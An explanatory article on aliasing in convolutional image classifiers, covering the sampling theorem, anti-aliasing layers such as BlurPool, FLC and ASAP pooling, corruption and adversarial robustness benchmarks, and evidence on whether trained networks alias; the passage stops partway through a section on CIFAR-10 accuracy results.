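# Does removing aliasing make convolutional networks more accurate and more robust?

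## Aliasing, the filters that remove it, and how robustness is measured

A convolutional neural network processes images through a stack of layers, most often to name the object in a photograph. A convolutional layer slides small grids of weights (filters, or kernels) across its input and produces feature maps, which are grids of numbers recording how strongly each filter responds at each position. The network then usually applies a nonlinearity such as the ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. At several points it also shrinks the maps, typically halving their height and width. This saves memory and computation and lets later filters cover a larger part of the original image.

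The usual way to shrink a feature map is to keep only every second row and column. This is called subsampling, and the spacing between the kept positions is the stride. Subsampling an unfiltered signal is discouraged in signal-processing textbooks because a pattern that varies too fast for the sparser grid appears on it as a slower pattern that was not in the original. This distortion is called aliasing, and it also explains why wheels in films sometimes seem to spin backwards. The standard remedy, anti-aliasing, is to apply a low-pass filter before subsampling, which keeps slow variation across the image and weakens fast variation. Most convolutional networks omit this step.

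Early networks blurred feature maps crudely before shrinking them, using average pooling, which replaces each small block of a map with its mean. Designers later switched to max-pooling because it classified better, which removed the blur. Interest in blurring returned with two papers. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) traced networks' sensitivity to one-pixel shifts to neglect of the sampling theorem. *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again* (Zhang, 2019) proposed a way to restore the filter with little extra computation.

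A low-pass filter discards information and adds none. Fine texture can be what separates two classes, so on the face of it a filtered network should do slightly worse, and Zhang describes this as the natural expectation.

Subsampling discards information whether or not a filter comes first, so the objection is weaker than it looks. Halving a row of 100 numbers leaves 50. Without a filter, those 50 numbers hold the sum of the slow and fast content, and in general nothing computed from them alone can separate the two. With a filter, they hold only the slow content. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks*, Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues (2021) propose two ways aliasing might do harm. A network might learn to rely on aliasing artefacts and then fail on images with a different mix of fine and coarse detail. Or the artefacts might corrupt useful features,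 so that training never finds the correlations those features would have supported. They also note the counterargument that training can teach the network to ignore the artefacts if they do not correlate with the labels. Theory alone does not settle which of these happens.

### Where the subsampling sits

Networks usually subsample inside two very common layers rather than in a separate layer. One is a convolution with stride 2, which moves its kernel two positions at a time. This gives the same output as computing an ordinary convolution at every position and then deleting every second value in each direction. Grabinski, Jung and colleagues (2022) note in *FrequencyLowCut Pooling* that software often computes it this way.

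Max-pooling splits in the same manner. It slides a small window over the map and outputs the largest value in each window; with stride 2, the window jumps two positions. Zhang writes this as

MaxPool(k, s) = Subsample(s) ∘ Max(k)

where k is the width of the window, s is the stride, and the operation on the right comes first. The max at every position does no harm here, since shifting the input merely shifts the output. The trouble starts with the subsampling, and the decomposition opens a gap in which to put a filter. Earlier work had treated blurring and max-pooling as rival ways to shrink a map, so that a designer had to pick one.

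### The aliasing formula

Any row of numbers x(n) is a sum of waves. Let X(ω) be the amount of the wave with frequency ω, where ω is in radians per sample. The wave is constant at ω = 0 and flips sign at every sample at ω = π, which is the highest frequency a row of samples can represent.

Now keep only the even-numbered samples, so that y(n) = x(2n). Chaman and Dokmanić (2020), in *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, give the spectrum of the shortened row:

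Y(ω) = ½ [ X(ω/2) + X(ω/2 + π) ]

The derivation starts by multiplying x(m) by (1 + (−1)^m)/2, which equals 1 at even positions and 0 at odd ones. Because (−1)^m is a wave of frequency π, multiplying by it shifts the spectrum by π. The zero-filled row's spectrum is therefore the average of the original and the shifted copy. Removing the odd positions then doubles every frequency, which accounts for the ω/2.

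The term X(ω/2) is the low-frequency half of the original, which the smaller map should keep. The term X(ω/2 + π) is the aliased part. It is zero if the original row has no content above π/2. This is the sampling theorem applied to stride 2, which requires the sampling rate to be at least twice the highest frequency present. Half the sampling rate is called the Nyquist limit.

For example, the fast wave cos(3πn/4) and the slow wave cos(πn/4) both take the values 1, 0, −1, 0 at positions 0, 2, 4 and 6. If the odd positions are removed, the two waves become identical.

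Smith (2007), in *Downsampling Theorem (Aliasing Theorem)*, proves that downsampling with stride L cuts the spectrum into L equal pieces, overlays them and averages them. Smith (2007) checks this by computer in *Illustration of the Downsampling/Aliasing Theorem in Matlab*, but four samples are enough to check it by hand. The row 1, 2, 3, 4 has the discrete Fourier transform 10, −2+2j, −2, −2−2j. Adding the two halves and dividing by two gives 4, −2. Stride 2 keeps 1, 3, whose transform is also 4, −2. In an image, stride 2 acts along both axes, so four pieces of the spectrum overlap and three of them are aliases.

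### A worked example

Zhang gives the example of the row [0,0,1,1,0,0,1,1], with the right end wrapping round to the left. Max-pooling with a window of 2 and a stride of 2 gives [0,1,0,1]. Shifting the input by one position changes the output to [1,1,1,1], so the alternating pattern is lost even though the input has only moved.

Splitting the layer into two steps, taking the max at every position and then subsampling, shows where this comes from. The first step produces [0,1,1,1,0,1,1,1]. Subsampling then keeps the values at even positions for one version of the input and the values at odd positions for the shifted version. If a filter first replaces each value with a weighted average of itself and its two neighbours, with weights ¼, ½ and ¼, the row becomes [.5,.75,1,.75,.5,.75,1,.75]. Subsampling now gives [.5,1,.5,1] for one version and [.75,.75,.75,.75] for the other, which still differ,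 but by much less.

The aliasing formula explains all of these numbers. The densely pooled row is the sum of a constant 0.75, a wave of frequency π/2 and height 0.5, and a wave of frequency π and height 0.25. Subsampling turns the wave at π into a constant, −0.25 on the even grid and +0.25 on the odd one, so the two unfiltered outputs have means of 0.5 and 1. The filter removes this wave completely, so both filtered outputs have a mean of 0.75. It only halves the wave at π/2, which lies exactly on the Nyquist limit, and the half that remains causes all of the difference between the two filtered outputs.

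### Shift invariance and shift consistency

An operation is shift-equivariant if shifting its input shifts its output by the same amount, and shift-invariant if shifting its input leaves its output unchanged. Classifiers should ideally be shift-invariant, since moving a dog two pixels to the left doesn't change the correct label.

Azulay and Weiss connect invariance to the sampling theorem. Many networks end with global average pooling, which reduces each final feature map to its mean. If no layer subsamples, a shift of the image only moves the final maps about, and (leaving the edges aside) their means cannot change. With subsampling the conclusion survives on one condition, for which Azulay and Weiss use the older term "shiftable": linear interpolation from the kept positions x_i must recover the response r at every skipped position,

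r(x) = Σ_i B(x − x_i) r(x_i)

where B is a fixed interpolating function. Summing both sides over all x gives K Σ_i r(x_i), where K is a constant. The total over all positions does not depend on where the object stands, so the total over the kept positions does not either. By the sampling theorem, a map is shiftable only if it contains nothing above the Nyquist limit.

Nonlinearities break this equality between the means. If we subtract 0.75 from each value of the two filtered outputs in the worked example and apply a ReLU, the striped output becomes [0,.25,0,.25], with mean 0.125, while the flat one becomes all zeros. Chaman and Dokmanić show that stronger blurring does not fix this in general, and that even an ideal low-pass filter would not, because the two subsampled maps always differ somewhat and the ReLU cuts them off at different places.

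Their own method uses no filter. Downsampling an image with stride 2 can keep any one of four grids of values, and the method keeps the grid with the largest norm. Shifting the image produces the same four grids in a different order, so the layer picks the same one, up to a shift. The aliased content remains, so stability under shifts, even when perfect, does not prove that a network is free of aliasing.

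The practical measure is shift consistency, which is how often a network gives the same label to two randomly shifted copies of one image. Zhang shifts small images circularly, so that pixels leaving one side re-enter at the other, and takes shifted crops from larger ones. With crops, new content also enters at the borders, which may cause some of the inconsistency. Shift consistency doesn't measure correctness, so a classifier that gave every image the same label would be perfectly consistent.

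### BlurPool and what small filters let through

Zhang built the BlurPool layer from this analysis. It blurs a feature map with a small fixed filter and then subsamples it, in one operation. It replaces the subsampling in three common types of layer. Max-pooling with stride 2 becomes max-pooling with stride 1, followed by BlurPool. A strided convolution with its ReLU becomes a convolution with stride 1, then the ReLU, then BlurPool. BlurPool with a smoother filter replaces average pooling, which already blurs with a crude one.

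The filters are called binomial because their weights come from the rows of Pascal's triangle, such as [1,1], [1,2,1] and [1,4,6,4,1]. Each row is divided by its sum so that a flat region keeps its value. In two dimensions the filter is the product of a row and a column, so [1,2,1] becomes a 3-by-3 grid with 4/16 at the centre, 2/16 at the sides and 1/16 at the corners. The weights stay fixed during training, so the layer adds no parameters. It does add some computation, because a convolution that used to run at every second position now runs at every one. Zhang left the first strided convolution in several networks unchanged for that reason.

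How much aliasing such a filter stops depends on its frequency response, the fixed factor by which it multiplies a wave at frequency ω. For [1,2,1]/4, the response is (1 + cos ω)/2 = cos²(ω/2). For [1,4,6,4,1]/16, it is cos⁴(ω/2), and each further pair of weights raises the exponent by two. The table lists the responses at four frequencies. With stride 2, an ideal filter would have a response of 1 below π/2 and 0 above it.

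| Filter | π/4 | π/2 (cut-off) | 3π/4 | π |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [1,1]/2 | 0.92 | 0.71 | 0.38 | 0 |
| [1,2,1]/4 | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.15 | 0 |
| [1,4,6,4,1]/16 | 0.73 | 0.25 | 0.02 | 0 |
| [1,6,15,20,15,6,1]/64 | 0.62 | 0.13 | 0.003 | 0 |

At the cut-off, [1,2,1]/4 still passes half the amplitude and [1,4,6,4,1]/16 passes a quarter. Both pass only slightly less just above the cut-off, and everything they pass there becomes an alias. Longer filters leak less, but they also weaken content that the smaller map could have held without distortion. The seven-weight filter, for example, removes more than a third of the amplitude at π/4. Vasconcelos and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between reducing aliasing and preserving information. No small filter avoids it, and neither does a very wide binomial filter. Binomial filters approximate a Gaussian, and Grabinski and colleagues point out that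 a Gaussian's frequency response never reaches zero, so even a perfect, infinitely wide Gaussian blur would reduce aliasing without removing it.

### Filtering before the nonlinearity

Vasconcelos and colleagues keep the binomial filters but move them from where Zhang puts them in a strided convolution, which is after the ReLU. They object that filtering there also smooths the ReLU's output, which changes the network beyond anti-aliasing, and that it removes fast variation too early. The high frequencies a ReLU creates are harmless until the next subsampling step, and any trainable layers in between might use them.

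Their design therefore filters at the subsampling step and before the nonlinearity. In their preferred variant, the "post-filter", the network convolves at every position, applies a low-pass filter, subsamples, and then applies the ReLU. They compare it with three alternatives. One filters before the convolution, one filters both before and after it, and one subsamples as part of a filter that precedes the convolution, which widens the area of the input that the trainable kernel covers. An added filter also changes the gradients during training and the reach of each kernel, and the comparisons are meant to separate these side effects from anti-aliasing. They add filters only at selected layers, and judge which layers benefit by accuracy on ordinary test images.

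The high frequencies that a ReLU creates limit every remedy in this section. When the input is a pure cosine of frequency ω, the output is a row of humps with flat stretches between them. That shape is the sum of a constant, the original wave, and progressively smaller waves at 2ω, 4ω and so on. If ω is π/3, the original wave is below the limit for stride 2, but the wave at 2ω = 2π/3 is above it. Smooth nonlinearities such as GELU and Swish also create new frequencies, though these weaken faster as frequency increases. Azulay and Weiss observe that this differs from linear systems, where one good filter protects everything downstream. In a network, removing all the excess frequencies before one subsampling step does not guarantee that the next will be free of aliasing.

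### FLC pooling

FrequencyLowCut pooling, or FLC pooling, drops the small filter and works on the spectrum directly. Grabinski and colleagues apply these steps to every channel of a feature map:

1. Compute the two-dimensional discrete Fourier transform of the map. A 32-by-32 map yields 32 by 32 coefficients, one for each combination of horizontal and vertical frequency.
2. Rearrange the coefficients so that the lowest frequencies lie in the middle.
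3. Cut out the central half in each direction, here 16 by 16, and delete everything else.
4. Undo the rearrangement.
5. Apply the inverse transform, which yields a 16-by-16 map.

The crop filters and subsamples in one step. It removes frequencies above the new limit before they can fold back, so this layer adds no aliasing, and there is no filter width to choose. The nonlinearities that follow can still create new high frequencies, which the next FLC layer removes.

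In principle, an ordinary convolution could do the same job with a kernel shaped like a sinc function, sin(x)/x, which has a central peak and ripples that fade slowly on both sides. But the kernel would have to be as large as the feature map, and infinitely large for an unbounded signal, whereas kernels in convolutional networks seldom exceed 7 by 7.

### ASAP

The weakness of FLC pooling is ringing, also called the Gibbs phenomenon. Its sharp cut in the spectrum is equivalent to convolving the map with a sinc, whose ripples appear as faint repeated outlines near strong edges. The binomial filters do not cause ringing because all their weights are positive.

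Grabinski, Keuper and Keuper (2023), in *Fix your downsampling ASAP!*, respond with Aliasing and Sinc Artifact-free Pooling, or ASAP. (Their own expansion of the name has "Spectral" in place of "Sinc".) The layer is FLC pooling with one more step. Before the crop, it multiplies the spectrum by a Hamming window,

H(n) = α − (1 − α) cos(2πn/N), with α = 25/46 ≈ 0.54

where n runs across the N coefficients along one axis. The two-dimensional window is the product of two such curves. It equals 1 at the lowest frequency and declines smoothly from there. The paper also reports that repeated Fourier transforms nudged the image sideways through small numerical errors, and its implementation transposes the map before every other transform to cancel the drift.

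If N is the full width of the map, as the published order of steps implies, ASAP's window still equals 25/46 where the crop begins. The spectrum then drops from 0.54 to zero at the edge instead of from 1 to zero, which reduces the ringing but does not remove it. Multiplying the spectrum by this window is the same as convolving the map with the three weights 0.23, 0.54 and 0.23, which is very nearly the [1,2,1]/4 filter of BlurPool. ASAP therefore amounts to a light blur followed by FLC pooling, and comparing it with FLC pooling alone is partly a test of that blur.

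### Accuracy on clean and corrupted images

Clean accuracy is the share of unmodified test images, drawn from the same source as the training images, that a network labels correctly. Studies in this area often use the datasets CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. CIFAR-10 has 32-by-32-pixel images in ten classes. ImageNet has 1,000 classes, with about 1.2 million training images and 50,000 validation images. Networks usually process ImageNet images at 224 by 224 pixels. Image size matters for aliasing because a network has far fewer pixels to lose in a CIFAR-10 image.

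For damaged images the standard test is ImageNet-C, from Hendrycks and Dietterich (2019), in *Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations*. They applied 15 synthetic corruptions to the ImageNet validation images:

- noise: Gaussian, shot and impulse
- blur: defocus, frosted glass, motion and zoom
- weather: snow, frost, fog and brightness
- digital: contrast, elastic distortion, pixelation and JPEG compression

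Each of the 15 corruptions comes at five levels of severity, which makes 75 versions of every image. Under the rules, researchers should not train on these corruptions and should say so clearly if they do.

The summary score is the mean corruption error, or mCE. For a corruption c, add up the network's error rates over the five severities and divide by the same sum for AlexNet, a network from 2012:

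CE(c) = Σ_s E(s, c) / Σ_s E_AlexNet(s, c)

The mCE is the average of the 15 ratios, as a percentage. AlexNet scores 100 by construction, and lower is better. For example, if a network misclassifies 60 percent of foggy images and AlexNet misclassifies 80 percent, the network scores 75 for fog. Dividing by AlexNet's error stops the hardest corruptions from dominating the average, but it also means that an mCE of 75 is not an error rate of 75 percent. Some papers instead report plain average accuracy on corrupted images, which is not directly comparable with mCE.

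A network can also lower its mCE just by becoming more accurate in general, so Hendrycks and Dietterich define a relative mCE, which first subtracts each network's clean error from its errors on corrupted images to measure how much corruption increases error. A companion set, ImageNet-P, consists of short sequences in which an image changes slightly from frame to frame. Its score, the flip rate, measures how often the network's predicted label changes within a sequence, again relative to AlexNet. It extends the idea of shift consistency to noise, blur, rotation and other small changes.

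### Adversarial attacks and adversarial training

Corruption benchmarks measure average performance under image damage that does not depend on the network. An adversarial attack measures the worst case by searching for a small change, tailored to one image and one network, that makes the classifier err. "Small" usually means that the distance between the original and the altered image is at most a bound ε. The L-infinity distance is the largest change to any single pixel value, and the L2 distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

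With pixel values between 0 and 1, an L-infinity bound of ε = 8/255 lets an attack change every value by up to eight of the 256 brightness levels. This is the usual setting for CIFAR-10, where a common L2 bound is 0.5. The two bounds allow quite different attacks. Changing all 3,072 values of a CIFAR image by 8/255 gives an L2 distance of about 1.7, which exceeds the L2 bound, while changing a single value by 0.5 meets the L2 bound but is about 16 times the L-infinity limit. Robust accuracy, the share of test images that the network still labels correctly under attack, therefore means little without the attack, the type of bound and its size.

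The simplest attack in common use is the fast gradient sign method, FGSM. It computes the gradient of the loss L, the quantity that training minimises, with respect to the image x, and takes one full step in the direction that raises the loss:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Projected gradient descent, PGD, takes many smaller steps of size α. After each one it moves the result back inside the permitted region around the original image:

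x′ ← Clip( x′ + α · sign(∇L) )

PGD also often starts from several random points. For L2 bounds, each step follows the gradient itself instead of its sign. Papers use different numbers of steps and restarts, so "PGD" covers attacks of rather different strength.

A failed attack does not prove that no adversarial image exists. Measured robust accuracy is therefore an upper limit on the true figure, and a weak attack sets that limit too high. *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks* (Croce and Hein, 2020) explains how PGD can fail. PGD's step size is fixed and may suit one network badly. Worse, its usual loss, cross-entropy, goes flat when the network is extremely confident. Multiplying all of a network's output scores by 1,000 does not change its labels or make it harder to fool, but the network looks robust because the gradients round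 to zero and PGD has no direction to follow.

Croce and Hein's solution, AutoAttack, combines four attacks and requires no tuning. Two are versions of PGD that adjust their step size automatically. One uses the cross-entropy loss, and the other uses a loss that does not change when the network's scores are rescaled. The third, FAB, also uses gradients. The fourth, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image and relies only on the network's output, so vanishing gradients do not stop it. An image counts as robustly classified only if all four attacks fail. When Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 published models in 2020, it lowered the reported robust accuracy of 13 of them by more than ten percentage points. They proposed it as a minimum test for new defences, not a conclusive one.

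Adversarial training puts attacks to use during learning. Ordinary training chooses the weights θ that minimise the loss on the training images. Adversarial training minimises the loss on the worst permitted version of each image:

min over θ of the average of [ max over δ of L(x + δ, y; θ) ]

where y is the correct label and δ any change within the bound. In practice an attack stands in for the inner maximum. PGD approximates it well but needs a fresh gradient for every step on every image, which multiplies the cost of training. FGSM needs only one, which makes it attractive, except that such training can suddenly lose its robustness to multi-step attacks, a failure known as catastrophic overfitting. The accuracy of such a network under FGSM can stay high while this happens, so a test of it has to use PGD or AutoAttack.

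## Whether trained networks already avoid aliasing

A strided convolution applies its learned kernel just before subsampling, where a low-pass filter belongs, so training could in principle turn the kernel into one. If it did, training would already have solved the problem that BlurPool and its successors address, and any gains they bring would need another explanation. In *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks*, Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues (2020) ask separately whether a network has the capacity to learn such filters and whether training gives it any incentive to.

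### Which layers could learn to blur

A kernel must be at least two positions wide to blur. A kernel of width one multiplies every value by the same constant, so it scales all frequencies equally. With several input channels, it computes a weighted sum of them, which can weaken fast variation only where the fast waves in different channels cancel. Wider kernels can approximate a sharper cut-off, and a stack of small kernels can have the same effect as a larger one. For example, two convolutions with [1,1] are equivalent to one with [1,2,1].

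Later nonlinearities can undo an early blur, and so can skip connections, which carry a feature map around a group of layers and add it to the group's output. High frequencies that those layers removed can return in the sum. Vasconcelos and colleagues therefore look only at the operations between a subsampling step and the nearest nonlinearity or skip connection before it. They call this stretch the aliasing critical path, and it is the last place where a learned filter can act. ResNet-50, a widely used 50-layer network built from blocks with skip connections, subsamples in four kinds of place:

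| Where ResNet-50 subsamples | What lies on the critical path | Can it learn to blur? |
|---|---|---|
| First convolution | A 7-by-7 kernel | Yes |
| Max-pooling | Nothing trainable between the max and the subsampling | No |
| Main path of a strided block | A 3-by-3 kernel | Roughly |
| Skip connection around a strided block | A 1-by-1 kernel | No |

The last row is the most serious case. When a block halves the height and width of its feature map, the skip connection around it must do the same. ResNet-50 does this with a 1-by-1 convolution of stride 2, which uses only one position in four and so subsamples without any spatial filtering.

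EfficientNet, a family of networks designed partly by automated search, has no skip connections around its subsampling layers, and those layers use kernels of at least 3 by 3. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that added filters helped EfficientNet less than they helped ResNet-50. Within ResNet-50, filtering the strided skip connections raised accuracy most, and filtering the first convolution lowered it. Both results fit the analysis, but accuracy is only indirect evidence about aliasing. The critical path also shows only where a network lacks a final safeguard against aliasing. As Vasconcelos and colleagues acknowledge, earlier layers could smooth their output so heavily that little is left to alias.

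### How much a trained network aliases

Ribeiro and Schön (2021), in *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing*, measured this directly. They took a ResNet-34 that classifies 73.3 percent of ImageNet test images correctly and computed the Fourier transform of every channel just before and just after each subsampling step. Each coefficient of the smaller map averages four from the larger one, of which only the low frequency belongs there. Ribeiro and Schön treat a contribution as significant if its magnitude exceeds a tenth of the largest magnitude in the smaller map's transform. This gives four categories:

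- no pass: none of the four contributions is significant
- non-aliased: only the low frequency is significant
- aliased: a single high frequency is significant and appears in the place of the low one
- aliased-tangled: two or more contributions are significant, and the smaller map holds only their sum

On average across all channels, test images and downsampling points, roughly half of the coefficients fell into the last two categories. Most of these were tangled, which is the harder case to undo. Deep layers aliased more than early layers, where more coefficients were too small to matter.

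This network had not learned to prevent aliasing, although most of its strided layers had some capacity to. Whether the aliasing hurt it is much less clear. The proportions were almost identical for images it classified correctly and incorrectly. Ribeiro and Schön also attacked it with 100 steps of PGD under L-infinity bounds of increasing size. The share of aliased coefficients rose only slightly, and they concluded that aliasing did not seem to be the main reason the attack succeeded. (Later work found that adversarially trained networks alias less than ordinary ones.) Because Ribeiro and Schön's comparisons hold the network fixed, they cannot rule out that aliasing harms all images about equally, or that it did harm during training.

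"Half" is also a count of coefficients, and the threshold for counting one is low. A wave with a tenth of the largest amplitude carries a hundredth of its power. Chen, Gu and Fu (2024), in *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing*, measured power instead. They used a ResNet-50-based segmentation network, which labels every pixel of an image, on street scenes. At its three later halving steps, 5.4, 11.5 and 11.3 percent of the feature maps' power lay above the limit, an average of 9.4 percent. A 3-by-3 Gaussian blur before downsampling cut the average to 0.27 percent. The two results come from different networks and tasks, so they cannot be compared closely, but it is plausible that aliases appear at many frequencies while carrying a modest part of the signal's power.

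The limit that Chen and colleagues use is looser than the usual one. They argue that a layer which adds channels as it shrinks the map samples more densely than its stride suggests, and they define an equivalent sampling rate:

rate = min( K, √(C_out / C_in) ) / s

where K is the kernel's width, s the stride, and C_in and C_out the numbers of channels before and after. For a ResNet stage that doubles its channels at stride 2, the rate is √2/2 instead of 1/2, and the limit rises from π/2 to about 0.71π. By the ordinary limit, then, the share of power at risk would be at least 9.4 percent and probably more.

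### Aliasing in a channel and loss of information

A layer can alias in every channel and still lose no information. For example, with a stride of 2, one channel can keep the even positions in a row of numbers and a second channel the odd ones. Together they hold the whole row, though neither satisfies the sampling theorem alone. The first channel's spectrum is the sum of the two terms in the aliasing formula, and the second's is their difference, apart from a phase factor from the one-position offset. Later layers can add and subtract the two channels to recover both terms.

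Haider, Lostanlen and colleagues (2025), in *Aliasing in Convnets*, give the general condition for one-dimensional strided convolutions. At stride 2, with W_j(ω) the frequency response of the j-th filter, the layer's aliasing term is

G₁(ω) = ½ Σ_j W_j(ω) · W_j*(ω − π)

where the star marks the complex conjugate. The sum runs over all filters, so aliasing in one channel can cancel aliasing in another. In the even-and-odd example the two products are 1 and −1, and G₁ is zero. Haider and colleagues prove that a layer preserves the energy of every input, up to a constant factor, exactly when the aliasing terms vanish and the filters' combined response is flat. This is a statement about what linear layers can do, and it leaves open what trained classifiers have learned.

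A smaller experiment by Ribeiro and Schön suggests that networks do use this freedom. They trained networks to distinguish 400 frequencies in noisy 32-by-32 images of waves. Many of these frequencies become indistinguishable if a single channel is subsampled, so aliasing should greatly reduce accuracy. Yet a 20-layer ResNet reached 99.2 percent accuracy even though more than half of its internal coefficients aliased. ResNets also outperformed fully connected networks, which never downsample. With heavier noise, adding channels improved the ResNets' accuracy, but adding depth did not. Ribeiro and Schön suggest that redundancy between channels lets later layers recover information that is ambiguous in any single channel.

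Recovery is limited in an ordinary classifier. When a ResNet stage doubles the number of channels and quarters the number of positions, it keeps only half as many values, so it has to discard some information. Aliasing therefore mainly affects which information is lost at this step and how easily later layers can use the rest.

### What training does to the filters

The evidence is mixed on whether training gives networks an incentive to avoid aliasing. *Studying inductive biases in image classification task* (2022) tested a ResNet-50 with trainable 5-by-5 filters, one per channel, before its subsampling steps. It reports that the trained filters in the first downsampling block detected features and also removed high-frequency bands. Given enough capacity, then, training can produce filters that do some anti-aliasing.

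Training does not seem to push networks toward less aliasing. Zhang started the BlurPool filters of a VGG network (a plain stack of convolutions and max-pooling) at their usual binomial weights and let them change during training on CIFAR-10. Accuracy held, but shift consistency, which measures how often shifted copies of an image get the same label, fell from 98.0 to 97.5 percent for the three-weight filter and from 98.4 to 97.3 percent for the five-weight one. Both were still above the 96.6 percent of the network without blur. Training had moved the filters away from settings that gave more stable labels without lowering accuracy, as one would expect if the loss rewards correct labels but gives little additional reward for stability.

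Zhang also measured the smoothness of the ordinary convolutional kernels in VGG networks trained with fixed blur filters, using normalised total variation, which is larger when neighbouring weights in a kernel differ more. Kernels in the blurred networks were smoother than those in the baseline, and stronger blurring made them smoother still. They did not become rougher, as they would have been free to do if the fixed filter had taken over anti-aliasing from them, or as they might have done to sharpen their output and compensate for the blur. But kernel smoothness does not measure aliasing, and the fixed filter also blurs the gradients that pass back through it, which could smooth the kernels directly.

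### Whether data augmentation is a substitute

Data augmentation, which means training on altered copies of the images, such as shifted or recoloured ones, could supply the missing incentive, and for shifts it supplies much of it. In Zhang's CIFAR-10 experiments, training on shifted images raised the unfiltered VGG's consistency from 88.1 to 96.6 percent. The VGG with the seven-weight blur filter reached 98.1 percent without shifted training images and 98.8 percent with them.

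Azulay and Weiss argue that the two routes differ because augmentation produces only partial shift invariance, which is limited to patterns that resemble the training images. Full shift invariance covers any pattern.

In *The Lie Derivative for Measuring Learned Equivariance*, Gruver, Finzi and colleagues (2022) give the best evidence that training matters more than architecture. For 410 pretrained image classifiers, they calculated how fast the output changes when the image shifts by a tiny fraction of a pixel. BlurPool lowered this rate in a ResNet-50. Larger models, more training data and newer training methods could lower it further. Some of those methods rely mainly on blending images together, which has no obvious connection with shifts. After training, convolutional networks were no more stable than vision transformers of the same accuracy, although transformers have no built-in equivariance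 to small shifts.

Gruver and colleagues also show how aliasing produces this error. If a wave of frequency n takes on the false frequency Alias(n), it moves by the wrong amount when the image shifts, and for a horizontal shift its contribution to the squared error is proportional to

H_n² · (Alias(n) − n)²

where H_n is the wave's amplitude. In the convolutional networks they took apart layer by layer, much of the error came from downsampling and nonlinearities. Each layer's contribution, however, is its own error multiplied by the sensitivity of all the layers after it. Training can therefore shrink the total by making later layers ignore the artefacts, while the artefacts themselves remain. That would count as a substitute for anti-aliasing if stable outputs are all one wants. It may also be a less dependable one, since the error was larger on test images than on training images and larger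 again on medical images unlike either. Convolutional networks and transformers showed this gap to a similar degree.

Vasconcelos and colleagues also compared augmentation with anti-aliasing. They trained four versions of ResNet-50 for 180 epochs each: a baseline, one with fixed blur filters, one with RandAugment (which applies randomly chosen distortions to the training images), and one with both. They then divided the spectrum of the test images into 16 bands and deleted one band at a time. Removing low frequencies hurt all four networks most. The anti-aliased network beat the baseline whichever band was missing. The RandAugment network beat the baseline only when the lowest bands were missing and did worst of the four elsewhere, especially in the middle of the spectrum. Adding the filters to RandAugment removed this weakness and gave the largest gains. Results were similar with 8 and 32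 bands.

The experiment shows which frequencies each network relies on. The RandAugment result is more informative than the anti-aliasing result, because the RandAugment network and the baseline were almost equally accurate on intact images (77.32 and 77.36 percent). Its different profile therefore reflects a shift towards relying on the middle frequencies, which carry much of an image's texture. The anti-aliased network was already 0.4 points more accurate than the baseline on intact images, so some advantage in every band is unsurprising.

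Vasconcelos and colleagues say the results confirm that augmentation alone cannot prevent aliasing, but the experiment does not establish this. It removes frequencies from the input and records the predicted labels without measuring any feature map, and nonlinearities can recreate high frequencies that the input no longer contains. Stronger support for their conclusion comes from the strided skip connections, whose 1-by-1 kernels cannot blur, however much augmented data the network is trained on.

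### Newer networks

Modern convolutional networks change their predictions less often than ResNet-50 when an image shifts, but they still sometimes do. Shifman and Weiss (2024), in *Lost in Translation*, moved the crop taken from each of 1,000 ImageNet images by one pixel. The predicted label stayed the same 94.5 percent of the time for ResNet-50, 97.9 percent for the large version of ConvNeXt, a convolutional design from 2022, and 99.1 percent for a network built to be free of aliasing. Since the label sometimes changed even without aliasing, aliasing cannot be the only cause of these changes.

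Circular shifts, which bring in no new pixels at the border, give a cleaner result. *Alias-Free Convnets* (2023) reports that consistency rose step by step to 100 percent, even for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, as its modifications removed the sources of aliasing. The grid-selection method of Chaman and Dokmanić, which leaves the aliased content in place, barely improved on the baseline for fractional shifts. Ordinary training had evidently not removed the aliasing in that baseline. The alias-free version was 1.08 points less accurate, mainly because of its altered normalisation layers, which rescale the feature maps.

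Recent studies measure related quantities, but none repeats Ribeiro and Schön's count at the strides of a current image classifier. *Translation-Equivariance of Normalization Layers and Aliasing in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) tested whether normalisation layers create frequencies that their feature maps cannot represent. Most layers left a power density of about 10⁻¹², practically zero, in the band at risk of aliasing, but one left about 10⁻². *UNet-AF* (2026), a redesign of a popular network for image-to-image tasks, still replaces the pooling, upsampling, activation and normalisation layers to suppress aliasing.

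*Feature-Spectral Fragility in Segmentation* (2026) measured high-frequency energy inside three medical segmentation networks, though not at their subsampling steps. On colonoscopy images, the convolutional network had the lowest share of energy at high frequencies (0.071, against 0.107 for a transformer), but its performance fell the most when a low-pass filter removed high frequencies from its features. On skin-lesion images, its share was again the lowest, but the performance of the third network, a state-space model, fell slightly more. A network trained to use high frequencies can therefore depend heavily on them even when they hold a small share of its energy. A filter inserted before training may have quite different effects from one added afterwards.

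## Accuracy on ordinary test images

Trained networks alias, but later layers may compensate for some of the damage, so the effect of filtering on clean accuracy has to be measured. In 2019 Zhang added BlurPool to nine ImageNet networks from five families (AlexNet, VGG, ResNet, DenseNet and MobileNet) and trained each network three times, with blur filters of two, three or five weights. All 27 filtered networks were more accurate than their unfiltered originals, by 0.03 to 1.95 percentage points.

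The three filters raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.16 percent to 76.81, 76.83 and 77.04 percent, a gain of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Moving from ResNet-50 to ResNet-101, which has twice as many layers, raises accuracy by 1.2 points, so a fixed filter with no trainable weights gave more than half the gain from doubling the network's depth.

Zhang used already trained unfiltered networks from the software library PyTorch and trained only the filtered ones, so differences in software or hardware could have affected the comparison. Zhang also doesn't report how much the results vary between random seeds. The 27 results use only nine baselines, each shared by three filtered versions of the same network, so a baseline that was weak by chance would inflate three gains at once.

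### Shifted training images on CIFAR-10

On CIFAR-10, the accuracy gain from anti-aliasing depended on whether the training images included shifted copies. Without shifted copies, the accuracy of Zhang's VGG network rose from 91.6 percent to as much as 93.2 percent on unshifted test images. On randomly shifted ones, it rose from 87.4 to 93.0 percent with the widest filter.

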